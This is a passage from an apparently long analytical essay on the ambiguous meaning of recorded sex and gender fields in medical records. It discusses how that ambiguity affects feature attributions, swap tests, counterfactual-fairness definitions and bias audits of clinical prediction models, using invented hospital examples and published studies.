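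The review recommends that, by default, questions about sex should ask for biological sex, which it equates with sex at birth, and offer "male" and "female" as the possible answers. Times Higher Education's *‘Widespread loss’ of sex data in gender question confusion* (2025) reports that the review urges public bodies to collect data on both sex and gender identity. The review advises against combining the two in one question. According to Personnel Today, it also advises against using the word "gender" in questions, because the word can mean sex, social roles or identity.

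Its most contested proposal was that the National Health Service (NHS) stop changing the sex or gender marker in patients' records. Patients throughout the UK can have this marker changed on request and receive a new NHS number, according to Sex Matters, a group that campaigns for records of biological sex. In *Sullivan review* (2025), a letter sent to health professionals eight days after the review was published, NHS England accepted that the process posed a serious safeguarding risk. The health secretary ordered an immediate stop to changes for patients under 18, according to NHS North East London's *Sullivan review*. The health minister Karin Smyth told Parliament in March 2026 that the department was still assessing the wider recommendations (Smyth 2026, *Data, Statistics and Research on Sex and Gender Independent Review*).

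Mermaids, a charity that supports transgender young people, opposes the restriction on markers. It agrees that the NHS needs better records of body parts that affect clinical risk, but argues that a male-female marker oversimplifies human diversity. Trans Safety Network (2025) also objects to the review's origins, noting that the minister who commissioned it presented it as a response to "the slow creep of wokeism" in science.

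Albert and Delano disagree with the review about how useful sex assigned at birth is, arguing that it has never captured medically relevant information particularly well. They would rather researchers use hormone status, gender identity and an organ inventory (a list of the organs a patient has). The warning in *Sex in the medical machine* that readers may mistake sex categories for biological causes also applies to the review's proposal. A column that strictly recorded birth sex would be more clearly defined, but it might make that mistake even more likely.

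Both sides reject a single field that could mean either sex or gender identity. The Sullivan Review, Gender Harmony, and Albert and Delano all distinguish the two and want whoever collects the data to say which one they mean. Their proposals for data collection are also partly compatible, since a Gender Harmony record can include sex assigned at birth, labelled as such, alongside the patient's gender identity and organs.

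A marker that never changes means the same thing in 2015 and 2025, which is useful for statistics, but it doesn't show whether a patient still has a cervix or which haemoglobin range to use. An organ inventory can better show whether the patient has a cervix, and a hormone measurement can better guide the choice of range, but most past records are unlikely to include either in a consistent form. Deb and colleagues add that new categories may not improve a calculator's predictions if its source studies included too few patients in each.

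Better fields would not settle whether patients should be allowed to change or withhold their recorded birth sex. Supporters of a permanent marker see a risk to safety and accurate statistics in allowing this. McClure and colleagues describe the risk that a record will reveal someone as transgender without their consent, and they report that 23% of transgender people in the United States have avoided care for fear of mistreatment.

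## What does an attribution show when the field's meaning is unclear?

A Shapley value for the recorded sex field depends only on the fitted model and the data. Suppose two hospitals have identical entries in that column, as well as identical other inputs and outcomes, but one copied the entries from birth certificates and the other asked patients for their gender. The same training procedure would produce the same model at both, and every patient would get the same attribution. Changing the column's heading from "sex" to "gender" wouldn't change the attributions either. An attribution therefore scores the column, and the score would be the same for any fact that could have produced the same entries.

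The distinction matters mainly for patients whose birth sex, hormones, documents and identity differ, and they are usually too few to affect the score.

### Two hospitals with nearly the same attribution

An invented example shows how large the error for those patients can be. Two hospitals each have 10,000 patients: 4,950 cisgender women, 4,950 cisgender men, 50 transgender women who take oestrogen and 50 transgender men who take testosterone. The risk of a disease is 0.20 for people whose main sex hormone is oestrogen and 0.10 for people whose main sex hormone is testosterone. Neither hospital knows this, and each fits a model whose only input is its recorded sex field. Hospital 1 records sex assigned at birth, and Hospital 2 records current gender.

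At Hospital 1, the 5,000 patients marked F are the cisgender women and the transgender men. The model learns their average risk, and does the same for the patients marked M:

- F: (4,950 × 0.20 + 50 × 0.10) / 5,000 = 0.199
- M: (4,950 × 0.10 + 50 × 0.20) / 5,000 = 0.101

At Hospital 2, everyone marked F has mainly oestrogen and everyone marked M has mainly testosterone, so the model predicts 0.200 for F and 0.100 for M. The average prediction is 0.150 at both hospitals. Because the model has only one input, the attribution to F is the prediction for F minus that average.

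| | True risk | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution to "F" | | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| Cisgender woman | 0.20 | 0.199 | 0.200 |
| Cisgender man | 0.10 | 0.101 | 0.100 |
| Transgender woman | 0.20 | 0.101 | 0.200 |
| Transgender man | 0.10 | 0.199 | 0.100 |

Hospital 1's model halves the predicted risk of transgender women and doubles that of transgender men, yet the attributions differ by only 0.001. An auditor couldn't detect that difference, because chance variation in who falls ill gives each attribution a standard error of about 0.0035. Overall accuracy wouldn't help either, because the AUROC is nearly the same at Hospital 1 (0.596) and Hospital 2 (0.598). A transgender woman at Hospital 1 who asked for an explanation would learn that "M" had lowered her predicted risk by 0.049, which is true of the model but would mislead her about her own risk.

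Real columns can mix the two definitions. In *Development of a natural language processing algorithm*, Ehrenfeld, Gottlieb and colleagues (2019) searched records from 2001 to 2016 at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee and found 234 patients with both a word such as "transgender" in their notes and a related billing code. The hospital had changed the gender marker of 42 of them (18%). If Hospital 1 had changed markers at the same rate, 9 of its 50 transgender women would be marked F and 41 M. Two women with the same hormones and true risk could then get predictions of 0.199 and 0.101 from the same model, while the attribution to F would still round to 0.049.

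### A social cause would produce the same columns

Now suppose that hormones have no effect on the disease. Instead, doctors investigate symptoms later in patients they see as women, and the delay raises those patients' risk to 0.20. If doctors see the transgender women as women and the transgender men as men, every number in the table stays the same. The remedy would be different, because the hospital would need to change how its doctors respond to symptoms.

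Researchers draw both social and biological explanations from a single column. Albert and Delano describe a Spanish study of COVID-19 records that appears to have taken patients' sex from the demographic field. Its proposed explanations for differences between male and female patients included women's caring responsibilities and ovarian hormones. An attribution to the field would have fit either explanation equally well.

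### One calculator, three ways to fill in the field

Poteat, Lett and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Race and Gender Classifications on Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Estimates*, provide a real counterpart to the two hospitals. They used a common US calculator that estimates the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. Guidelines recommend a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, when the estimate reaches 7.5%. The calculator accepts only "male" or "female", so the researchers ran it three times for each of 78 Black transgender women with HIV.

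| Entry in the sex field | Average estimated risk | Statin recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Male for everyone (sex assigned at birth) | 6.6% | 24 (30.8%) |
| Female for everyone (gender identity) | 4.4% | 16 (20.5%) |
| Female only for those taking hormones | 5.1% | 18 (23.1%) |

The calculator's formula is public, so anyone can work out exactly how the entry affects the estimate, but a clinician can't learn from it which entry to choose. In *Cardiovascular Disease Risk Estimation for Transgender and Gender-Diverse Patients*, Poteat, Rich and colleagues (2023) report similar figures for a slightly larger group from the same cohort and say it is unclear what the sex variable represents. They add that the estimates may also be wrong for women after menopause and for men with low testosterone.

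Nobody yet knows which of the three rows is closest to the truth, because the study was not designed to record heart attacks and strokes. Current hormones may not indicate the right row as clearly as they do in the invented example. *Changes in cardiometabolic risk factors in transmasculine individuals over 10 years* found that people who had taken testosterone for years tended to fall between cisgender men and women on measures of heart risk. Those over 45 were mostly closer to cisgender women, possibly because they had started treatment later. For such patients, both "male" and "female" could give a wrong estimate.

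### "Male sex" in an HIV model

The 2019 HIV-risk model by Marcus and colleagues shows how this ambiguity can matter. The review *Artificial intelligence in HIV research* reports that they used the records of about 3.7 million patients in California. LASSO regression kept 44 of 81 candidate predictors, and male sex was among the six most predictive. The model reached an AUROC of 0.84 on validation data. It flagged 46% of the men who went on to acquire HIV and none of the women.

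The weight on male sex has several possible explanations. The model has a separate input for men who have sex with men, but many records lack information about a patient's partners, so "male" may stand in for it. The weight may also reflect anatomy or differences in who gets tested. The patients marked M probably included some transgender women.

The marker's meaning could matter most for transgender women. Ehrenfeld and colleagues cite evidence that transgender women have higher rates of HIV than cisgender women, cisgender men or transgender men. An M in a transgender woman's record raises her score, while an F puts her in the group in which the model identified no cases. She could therefore lose an offer of PrEP by correcting her record, although her risk hadn't changed. If the software identifies men who have sex with men partly from the sex field, the correction could also remove that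 input's contribution to her score.

Marcus and colleagues discussed whether a model for females might suit transgender women best. Albert and Delano object that not all transgender women have an F in their records. Marcus and colleagues could not measure how well their model worked for patients of different gender identities, because too few transgender patients had received an HIV diagnosis.

Because HIV is rare, the result for "females" is also sensitive to who is in that group. Suppose 10,000 patients marked F include 50 transgender women, of whom 2% acquire HIV in a year, and 9,950 other patients, of whom 0.01% do. Each group would have about one infection, so 0.5% of the patients would account for about half of the infections. Changing how the hospital records those 50 people could then greatly change the model's apparent detection rate for "females".

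### "Gender" in a suicide-risk model

*Predicting Risk of Suicide Attempts Over Time Through Machine Learning* (Walsh, Ribeiro and Franklin, 2017) used Vanderbilt's records to distinguish 3,250 patients who had attempted suicide from 1,917 with other or unclear self-injuries. The model, a random forest, combines the votes of 500 decision trees. It reached an AUROC of 0.84 with data up to a week before the attempt and 0.80 with data up to two years before. The paper codes gender as M or F and reports that age, gender and race were "consistently informative".

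The journal received the manuscript in August 2016, before Vanderbilt began collecting gender identity. This timing supports Albert and Delano's view that the column held something else. Ehrenfeld and colleagues' search covers the same hospital and much of the same period, so the column probably mixed original markers with changed ones.

In the original paper, men made up 52% of the patients who had attempted suicide and 53% of the comparison group, so gender alone would have predicted almost nothing, with an AUROC of about 0.50. The critique doesn't mention this problem. Gender might still help the model in combination with other inputs, for example if a certain prescription were a stronger warning sign in women than in men. Or its importance could be partly an artefact, because the measure adds up how much better the trees separate the two groups each time they split patients by gender,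 and some splits improve the separation only by chance.

The measure also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether M or F raised the predicted risk. Walsh and colleagues describe their findings on importance as tentative, associative and exploratory. Albert and Delano say the study found gender to be a significant factor, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. They also present the paper's remark that gender is a known risk factor as its reason for including the column. Walsh and colleagues used the remark to explain why they expected the two groups to differ, but the groups didn't differ on gender.

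The importance score also can't show whether the model misses patterns in suicide risk among transgender people, as Albert and Delano fear. The 234 transgender patients Ehrenfeld and colleagues identified were less than 0.1% of everyone treated at Vanderbilt. At that rate, Walsh and colleagues' 5,167 patients would include about five transgender people. The true number was probably higher, because Ehrenfeld's search required a billing code and many transgender patients have had psychiatric care. Even 50 would be only about 1% of the sample, and the model could be wrong about all of them without much effect on gender's importance score.

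### A sex score from the electrocardiogram

The recorded letter can also hide differences among people who share it. An electrocardiogram (ECG) measures the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. In *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography for the identification of a sex-related cardiovascular risk continuum*, Sau and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to predict recorded sex from ECGs. They used half of a set of 1.16 million recordings from Beth Israel Deaconess, the Boston hospital where MIMIC's data were collected. The network reached an AUROC of 0.943 on other recordings from the hospital and 0.971 on recordings from UK Biobank, a large study of British volunteers.

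The network's output is a number on a scale from female to male. Sau and colleagues calculated how far this number was from the patient's recorded sex and called the result a sex discordance score. A woman whose ECG resembles a typical man's has a high score. They then tested whether the score predicted death from heart disease, after adjusting for other characteristics. A hazard ratio above 1 means that patients with higher scores died of heart disease at a higher rate.

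| Group | Hazard ratio, women (95% interval) | Hazard ratio, men (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Boston outpatients with normal ECGs | 1.78 (1.18–2.70) | 1.00 (0.63–1.58) |
| UK Biobank | 1.33 (1.06–1.68) | 0.98 (0.80–1.20) |

All the women in each row have the same recorded sex, so the label can't explain why some were at higher risk than others. Women with high scores also had larger heart chambers, more muscle and less body fat. In a simple additive model, the attribution to "F" would be identical for every woman. Karabayir, Celik and colleagues (2025) developed a similar continuous measure in *Electrocardiographic sex index*. They argue that risk models use binary sex as a proxy for traits that weren't measured directly, and they question whether two categories can summarise those traits.

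Finding an effect in women but not in men doesn't by itself prove that the effect differs between the sexes. Albert and Delano warn that biologists often make this mistake and should test the difference directly. The intervals in the table imply a p-value for the difference of about 0.07 in Boston, 0.05 in UK Biobank and 0.01 for the two together. The evidence that the score matters more in women is therefore reasonably good, though weaker than the separate results suggest.

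Problems with the label used to train the network also affect the score. Sau and colleagues call that label biological sex, but MIMIC's documentation gives two incompatible definitions of the hospital's entries. A man mistakenly recorded as F would probably have a high discordance score and would add a man's risk of heart disease to the women's results. Such errors are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, which also appeared among the British volunteers.

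A high score can also mean that the network made a mistake. In *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiographic ‘sex discrepancy’ as a predictor of atrial fibrillation recurrence*, Pantelidis, Charitakis and Oikonomou (2025) raise this possibility about a related study, which linked a mismatch between the sex predicted from an ECG and the recorded sex to the return of an irregular heartbeat after treatment. They ask whether the balance of women and men in the data, and differences in how well the network recognises each, affected the result. They suggest calibrating such scores separately for each sex.

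### What would narrow the ambiguity?

Albert and Delano ask researchers to state who filled in the sex field, how, and whether the method changed while the data accumulated. If Hospital 1 added a note that the field records sex assigned at birth, clinicians would know not to rely on the prediction for a transgender woman, but they couldn't learn her actual risk from the note.

If Hospital 1 also recorded each patient's main sex hormone, a new model could predict the correct risk of illness, 0.20 or 0.10, for everyone. Given enough data, the hormone column would receive the whole attribution of 0.05 and birth sex would receive none. But the evidence for preferring hormones to birth sex would come entirely from the 100 transgender patients. On average, 10 of the 50 transgender women and 5 of the 50 transgender men would fall ill, and chance would erase or reverse that difference about one time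 in ten.

At Hospital 2, the hormone column would be useless for this, because it would match the gender column exactly. A model could put all its weight on either column, or split it between them, and make the same predictions. To separate the two, researchers would need patients for whom they differ, such as the 20% of Poteat and colleagues' participants who were not taking hormones. Likewise, if the social explanation were right and the delay in investigating symptoms were the real cause, the attribution at Hospital 1 would still go to the hormone column, because the patients with mainly oestrogen are the ones doctors see as women.

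A hormone field can be ambiguous too. A prescription doesn't show whether the patient takes the drug, and a single blood test doesn't show how long the hormone has been at that level. Poteat, Rich and colleagues ask how a risk estimate should account for the dose and duration of treatment, interruptions, surgery, and earlier exposure to the body's own hormones.

*Which reference range should we use for transgender and gender diverse patients?* reports that a working group of the World Professional Association for Transgender Health, convened in 2011, recommended keeping an organ inventory and asking for sex assigned at birth and gender identity in two separate questions. The article describes introducing new fields as slow and cumbersome.

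Even where the fields exist, staff often leave them empty. *When algorithms infer gender* cites a study of nearly 400,000 primary care patients in Ontario, of whom 0.8% had a gender identity on record. At Rush University Medical Center in Chicago, the field was filled in for 25% of nearly 50,000 unplanned admissions.

Complete fields can also be misleading. *Implementation of Gender Identity and Assigned Sex at Birth Data Collection* describes a patient whose legal sex, sex assigned at birth and gender identity were all recorded as male. The researchers concluded that he was transgender because his clinical notes mentioned gender-confirming surgery and hormones, but they counted him as cisgender in their analysis, which seemed to be how he wanted clinicians to see him. Patients may have good reasons for not disclosing that they are transgender, and a more detailed form wouldn't remove those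 reasons.

Some researchers try to fill the gaps by inferring who is transgender from diagnoses, prescriptions and notes, but their methods vary widely in accuracy. *When algorithms infer gender* reports that one method found 87% of the transgender and gender-diverse patients at Fenway Health. Among 1.5 million US veterans who had reported their gender and birth sex, another method that used only diagnosis codes found 34% of those who were transgender or gender-diverse, and fewer than half of the veterans it flagged were correct matches. An auditor who used the second method to check a model's accuracy for transgender patients would miss most of them and include many people who are not transgender.

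### Are conclusions about bias close to impossible?

Albert and Delano write that these problems make it "nigh on impossible" to draw conclusions about bias within models. They are discussing whether models give sex or gender too much or too little weight as a cause, and the examples support them on that question. Neither the attribution to "F" in the two hospitals nor the weight on "male" in the HIV model shows whether the field is standing in for hormones or anatomy, or for the way people are treated.

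This claim is too strong as a statement about bias in general. If 1% of the patients marked F belong in another category, moving them can change the group's average prediction by at most one percentage point. The same is true of M, so errors on this scale can't explain a ten-point difference between the two groups. The limit is weaker for error rates in rare diseases, because a small group of patients may account for many of the cases, as in the HIV example. Albert and Delano themselves report that Marcus and colleagues' model found no cases among "females", which is a finding about bias. They also recommend testing models for differences in performance whenever possible.

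Pessimism about auditing models for transgender patients is largely justified, and better sex and gender fields would solve only part of the problem. Ehrenfeld and colleagues found 234 transgender patients in 16 years of records at a large hospital. If 5% of them had the outcome a model predicts, an auditor would have about 12 cases. A model that detected 6 of the 12 could have a true detection rate from about 25% to 75%. Combining records from several hospitals would provide more cases, but only if "F" means the same thing in all of them or each hospital documents what it means.

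## What does a test change when it changes a patient's sex?

A swap test changes the sex entry in a patient's record, but an auditor could easily report the result as if the patient's sex had changed, even if the hospital had documented exactly what the field records. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Causation and Manipulability* draws a similar distinction about the claim that being female causes discrimination in hiring. The claim could mean that changing an applicant's sex, but not her qualifications, would change her salary or her chance of a job. More plausibly, it means that changing the employer's belief about her sex would do so.

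A hypothetical model for patients with chest pain shows the difference. It estimates the risk of a heart attack as 4%, plus 2 percentage points for each earlier visit to a cardiologist, 1 point for pregnancy and 3 points if the sex field contains "M". A pregnant woman with two earlier visits has an estimated risk of 9%. If an auditor changes the F in her sex field to M and runs the model again, the output is 12%. The operation is well defined, and anyone with the program can repeat it.

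"She would have got 12% if she had been a man" is a claim about the world. As a man she might have smoked more, or seen a cardiologist sooner, and she would probably not be pregnant. Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt (2017), in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, accept that sex can cause disease, but argue that we must agree on what the alternative is before we can state the size of its effect. Using race as their example, they ask whether people imagined as another race would be different from conception, which genes they would have and what kind of family would raise them. They add that epidemiologists rarely need to know what would have happened to particular men had they been women. Epidemiologists may instead want to know the effect of perceived sex, which is closer to what a swap test changes.

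### Patients who are not in the data

The auditor's 12% is the prediction for a pregnant patient marked M. Suppose the training data contained no such patient, and a second model checks for pregnancy first. It gives every pregnant patient 5% plus 2 points per visit, whatever the sex field contains, and treats everyone else as the first model does. The two models make the same prediction for every patient in the data, so no measure of accuracy on that data could distinguish them. But changing F to M raises the pregnant woman's predicted risk by 3 points in the first model and does not change it in the second.

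Both results correctly describe the programs. But the 12% is not evidence about anyone's risk of a heart attack, because it comes from the form of the equation and not from patients like this one. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* makes a related point about people when it calls a gynaecological disease "an odd counterfactual condition for men".

Statisticians call a missing combination of this kind a positivity violation. To estimate an effect of sex from data, they need otherwise comparable patients of both sexes, who can be hard to find, as in Tripathi and colleagues' surgical data. Tolbert's *Causal Agnosticism About Race* argues for withholding judgement on whether race is a cause, partly because of positivity violations and partly because it is ambiguous what a change of race would involve.

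Clinics can see patients whose combination of attributes is missing from the training data. For example, a transgender man whose record is marked M can be pregnant, and the model's untested answer could affect his care. Auditors therefore have good reason to test such records, but should report the results separately from any general comparison of women and men.

### Holding everything else fixed

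To make claims about the world, many researchers draw a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In the chest-pain case, one arrow runs from sex straight to the model's output. Another runs from sex to the number of cardiology visits, and from there to the output. An intervention, written "do", sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of what would normally determine it. The controlled direct effect is the difference that sex makes when a second intervention holds the visits fixed:

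CDE(*v*) = E[*Y* | do(*S* = male, *V* = *v*)] − E[*Y* | do(*S* = female, *V* = *v*)]

If a model outputs 8% for a woman who has had two visits and isn't pregnant, and 11% when an auditor changes her sex field from F to M, the effect is 3 percentage points. This swap test measures the effect of the sex field exactly, because the auditor can set every input by hand. Using the same calculation to measure the effect of the patient's sex requires much stronger assumptions.

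*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) discusses graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s, when the university accepted 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to departments with few places per applicant, and it vanished within departments. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal diagrams, proposed treating the direct effect of sex on admission as intentional discrimination, separate from the effect that runs through choice of department. In the chest-pain model, the corresponding indirect effect of sex runs through cardiology visits.

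### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, let the visits change too. By their definition, a prediction is fair to a woman if it would have been the same had she been a man, with everything that follows from being a man changed as well:

P(*Ŷ*(*S*←female) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *S* = female) = P(*Ŷ*(*S*←male) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *S* = female)

*Ŷ* is the prediction, the arrow marks the sex that the calculation assigns, and *X* is the rest of her actual record. The equation must hold for every possible prediction *y*, and a matching one must hold for men. The calculation has three steps:

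1. From her record, infer the background factors that don't depend on sex, such as how severe her symptoms are.
2. Set her sex to male.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on sex, then run the model.

Suppose doctors refer men sooner, so that a man makes one more visit than a woman with the same symptoms. The woman with two visits would have made three if she had been a man. The table compares the original formula with two alternatives for this woman, who isn't pregnant.

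| Predicted risk | Her output | With M in the field | With M and a third visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% + 2 per visit + 3 if M | 8% | 11% | 13% |
| 4% + 2 per visit | 8% | 8% | 10% |
| 4% + 2 per visit − 2 if M | 8% | 6% | 8% |

The formula without a sex field passes the swap test but isn't counterfactually fair, because it gives men credit for being referred sooner. The last formula uses the sex field to cancel the extra visit, which makes it counterfactually fair but also makes it fail the swap test. Kusner and colleagues describe the same problem in car insurance. People of one race prefer red cars but drive no worse than others, so pricing by colour alone overcharges them, and adding race to the regression corrects the error.

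The last column depends on the assumption about referrals. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are generally impossible to test fully, even with experiments, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data. A model can also meet their definition and still be inaccurate. If men with chest pain have more heart attacks for biological reasons, the last formula may underestimate their risk. When the researchers predicted the grades of US law students, their two fair models had errors about 5% and 6% larger than a model that used all the variables, including race and sex. Variants of the definition exempt some causal routes, which would let a hospital keep a difference that it considers physiological.

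### Can sex change while everything else stays the same?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to this whole way of detecting discrimination. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. To calculate direct and indirect effects of sex, researchers assume modularity. Each arrow in the diagram stands for a separate mechanism, which could change while the others stayed as they are.
2. Applied to sex, modularity implies that being a woman or a man would mean the same thing even if the links between sex and, say, choice of department disappeared.
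3. The sex that matters for discrimination is a social status. It consists partly of those links, including what people expect of women and men and how they treat them.
4. Changing what a status consists of changes the status itself, so the assumption of modularity is false.
5. Therefore, no well-defined effect of "sex on its own" can settle whether a practice discriminates.

They defend the third premise with an example about earlobes. An admissions officer who rejected people with attached earlobes would be irrational and perhaps unkind. But this wouldn't be the kind of discrimination people worry about with sex, because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. If schools steered children with attached earlobes away from mathematics, earlobes would become a category worth protecting, and being steered away would be part of what it meant to belong to that category.

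The fourth premise relies on the difference between causing something and being part of it. Hydrogen is part of water, not a cause of it. Removing a hydrogen ion from a water molecule leaves a hydroxide ion, which has different properties. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the association of mathematics with men is likewise part of what sex is in our society, so a diagram that leaves it out no longer describes the same category.

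In the chest-pain case, doctors may refer women later because they think of heart disease as a man's illness. A test that changes F to M but keeps the number of visits at two leaves this delay out of the direct effect. Yet the delay may be the most important way the woman's sex affected her care, and part of why people worry about a model that treats women differently.

The third premise is the easiest to dispute. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that a full defence of it is beyond the scope of their paper. The premise is plausible for shared expectations about who gets heart disease, but one woman's two visits look more like a result of how doctors treated her than a part of her sex. The argument concerns sex as a social status, so it gives no reason to doubt studies of how oestrogen affects arteries.

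### Replies

Some defences of sex as a cause answer a different objection, that sex can't be a cause because nobody can assign it in an experiment. *Causal Diagrams* discusses such traits and quotes the statistician Paul Holland's slogan, "no causation without manipulation". *Race and Sex Are Causes*, a 2014 commentary by Clark and Madelyn Glymour, rejects the objection. Kusner and colleagues cite the commentary in arguing that a plausible causal chain from sex to an outcome is enough to call unfairness real, even if nobody could manipulate the chain. Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce make a similar point in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*. They write that being born with two X chromosomes lowers people's salaries, although no one can change a person's chromosomes.

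These replies answer Holland but not Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who never rely on the practical difficulty. Kohler-Hausmann had set it aside in an earlier article, *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*.

In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, Weinberger (2023) responds to that earlier article by arguing that a good test changes a signal of the category without changing the category itself. In one well-known experiment, researchers sent employers similar CVs under stereotypically Black or white names. The names mattered only because they signaled race to employers, so the experiment could detect racial discrimination without changing anyone's race. The M in a patient's record can be a signal in the same way.

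This works best when the tester can isolate the signal. Weinberger describes a play that restaged a 2016 presidential debate with a man as Hillary Clinton and a woman as Donald Trump, using the same words and gestures. Many spectators liked the male Clinton less than the real one and wondered why he smiled so much. That doesn't prove Clinton's sex did her no harm, because people judge a smile differently in a man and a woman. A better test might have changed the smile too, but then it is hard to say what should stay the same. The pregnant woman's record has a simpler version of this problem, because "pregnant" still signals a woman after the F is changed to an M. Clinical notes and X-rays contain many more such signals.

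In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) respond to the modularity argument. They accept that a category can consist partly of social facts, and treat it as a summary of those facts, much as "red" summarises crimson and scarlet. They put the category in one causal model and the detailed facts in another, so modularity has to hold only within each model. We can then speak meaningfully of the category's effect if different ways of changing the detailed facts have roughly the same effect.

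In the chest-pain model, changing the letter adds 3 points, adding a visit adds 2, and doing both adds 5. An auditor has to choose which change to report, and Mossé and colleagues say that this choice is partly moral. They imagine a test of job interviews in which a man and a woman both wear skirts. The testers may know that skirts are part of gender and still hold dress fixed because they believe employers should treat the two applicants alike. Likewise, a hospital might keep the number of visits at two because it thinks patients with the same referral history deserve the same priority. A hospital that wanted to make up for late referrals would let the number of visits change. *How I Would have been Differently Treated* adopts this second approach as a general rule, changing group membership together with everything it causes.

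Another reply, *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024), uses backtracking counterfactuals to avoid assuming modularity. With these, an auditor leaves the causal laws intact and considers which earlier circumstances would have had to be different for the patient to be a man. The auditor would still need a believable account of those circumstances.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann have since clarified that they don't consider tests of discrimination impossible or misguided. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, they ask researchers to defend a theory of what the category is and a theory of fair treatment. Mossé and colleagues require something similar, so the two sides disagree less about how to run a test than about whether to call its result an effect of the category.

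### What an auditor can still conclude

Changing F to M raises a woman's predicted risk from 8% to 11%. This is a fact about the program, and it holds whatever sex is and whatever the field records. Clinicians can learn from it that a wrong entry can change a patient's predicted risk by 3 percentage points, and a hospital can use the same test to check a developer's promise that the model doesn't use the field.

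The swap alone doesn't show that the model discriminates against women. If men with the same history really have more heart attacks, the 3-point difference may make the model more accurate for both sexes. But the difference may instead reflect missed diagnoses, if doctors overlooked heart attacks in women in the training data. The swap gives the same result in both cases. To support a claim of discrimination, the auditor needs evidence about patients' actual risk and a reason why the patients being compared should be treated alike.

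An auditor who finds no change needs the same caution. The formula without a sex field gives the woman 8% whether her record says F or M, but if doctors refer women later than men, it would have given her 10% had she been a man. Mossé and colleagues point out that a test can rule out discrimination only if it covers every morally relevant comparison, and changing one letter in the record covers only one of them.

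## What can an audit find without interpretability?

Swap tests, comparisons of error rates and checks of the data before training all work without knowledge of a model's internals. Some researchers think medicine should rely on such tests and expect little from explanations.

### The case for testing over explaining

Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist who studies machine learning in health, worries that explanations make clinicians trust a model when they shouldn't. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* describes a 2020 talk by Ghassemi. Medical experts rated advice as less reliable when they believed it came from a machine, but it influenced their decisions almost as much. In another experiment, people caught fewer obvious errors when they could see a model's formula than when they couldn't. The Michigan experiment is consistent with Ghassemi's worry, since heat maps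 gave clinicians no clear protection from a biased model.

The philosopher Alex John London objects to the demand for explanations itself. London argues that evidence of benefit should be enough for a model, as it is for a drug. Doctors prescribe lithium for unstable moods without fully understanding how it works, because the evidence shows that it helps. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred very extensive operations for breast cancer because of a theory about how the disease spreads, until trials showed that smaller ones worked as well. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) reviewed 34 publications, found no consensus, and described London as a figurehead of the side that puts accuracy first.

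Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that developers don't have to choose between testing a model thoroughly and explaining it. Clinical trials are slow and expensive, and their patients often differ from those in ordinary practice. An explanation can expose an implausible model before a trial begins.

London's standard can also fail to protect women. A model can help patients on average while harming women, and a trial will reveal this only if someone reports women's results separately. Trials of any kind are also rare. Clinical Research News' *Global Effort to Overhaul Regulatory Framework for AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports an analysis of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which found that developers had tested three of them on whether they improved patients' health.

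Ghassemi mainly objects to using explanations at the bedside. In the talk, Ghassemi called for aggressive audits for bias and recommended using explanations in them. According to Cinà and colleagues, a 2021 article by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam likewise accepts explanations of how a model behaves in general, but not of its output for one patient, because users often can't tell whether a single explanation makes sense. Cinà and colleagues think this problem applies mostly to images. They argue that inputs from a health record, such as body mass index and glucose, have a clear meaning that a clinician can check. The recorded sex field is an exception because its meaning is less clear.

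*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* supports using explanations at the bedside as well, arguing that even an approximate explanation can help clinicians understand a model and justify their decisions.

### What comparisons by sex have found

The simplest audit compares error rates. The false-negative rate is the share of patients who have a disease, or who later die, that the model fails to flag. This rate often matters most in medicine because a missed patient may go without treatment.

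Straw, Rees and Nachev (2024), in *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction*, reviewed 60 papers on models of heart failure and found that only three drew attention to sex differences in performance. They then rebuilt published models from two public datasets, one of 299 patients with heart failure, used to predict who will die, and one used to detect coronary artery disease. They trained and tested each random forest 100 times on different random splits of the data.

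| Dataset and training | False-negative rate, women | False-negative rate, men |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure, original data | 36.0% | 28.5% |
| Heart failure, sexes balanced | 85.3% | 67.4% |
| Coronary disease, original data | 24.9% | 13.2% |
| Coronary disease, sexes balanced | 4.8% | 12.5% |

The researchers generated artificial female patients by interpolating between real ones, in order to balance the sexes. This reversed the gap in the coronary data. In the heart-failure data, it produced models that missed most deaths in both sexes, so those results are little help in judging fairness.

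Removing the sex field cut the heart-failure gap from 7.5 to 3.8 percentage points but widened the coronary gap from 11.7 to 12.5. A model can therefore miss far more women than men even when it isn't given the patient's sex.

The heart-failure gap is less certain than the published significance tests suggest. Only 34 women and 62 men in that dataset died, so the 7.5-point gap has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. The 100 splits all reuse the same 299 patients, so they add no new data.

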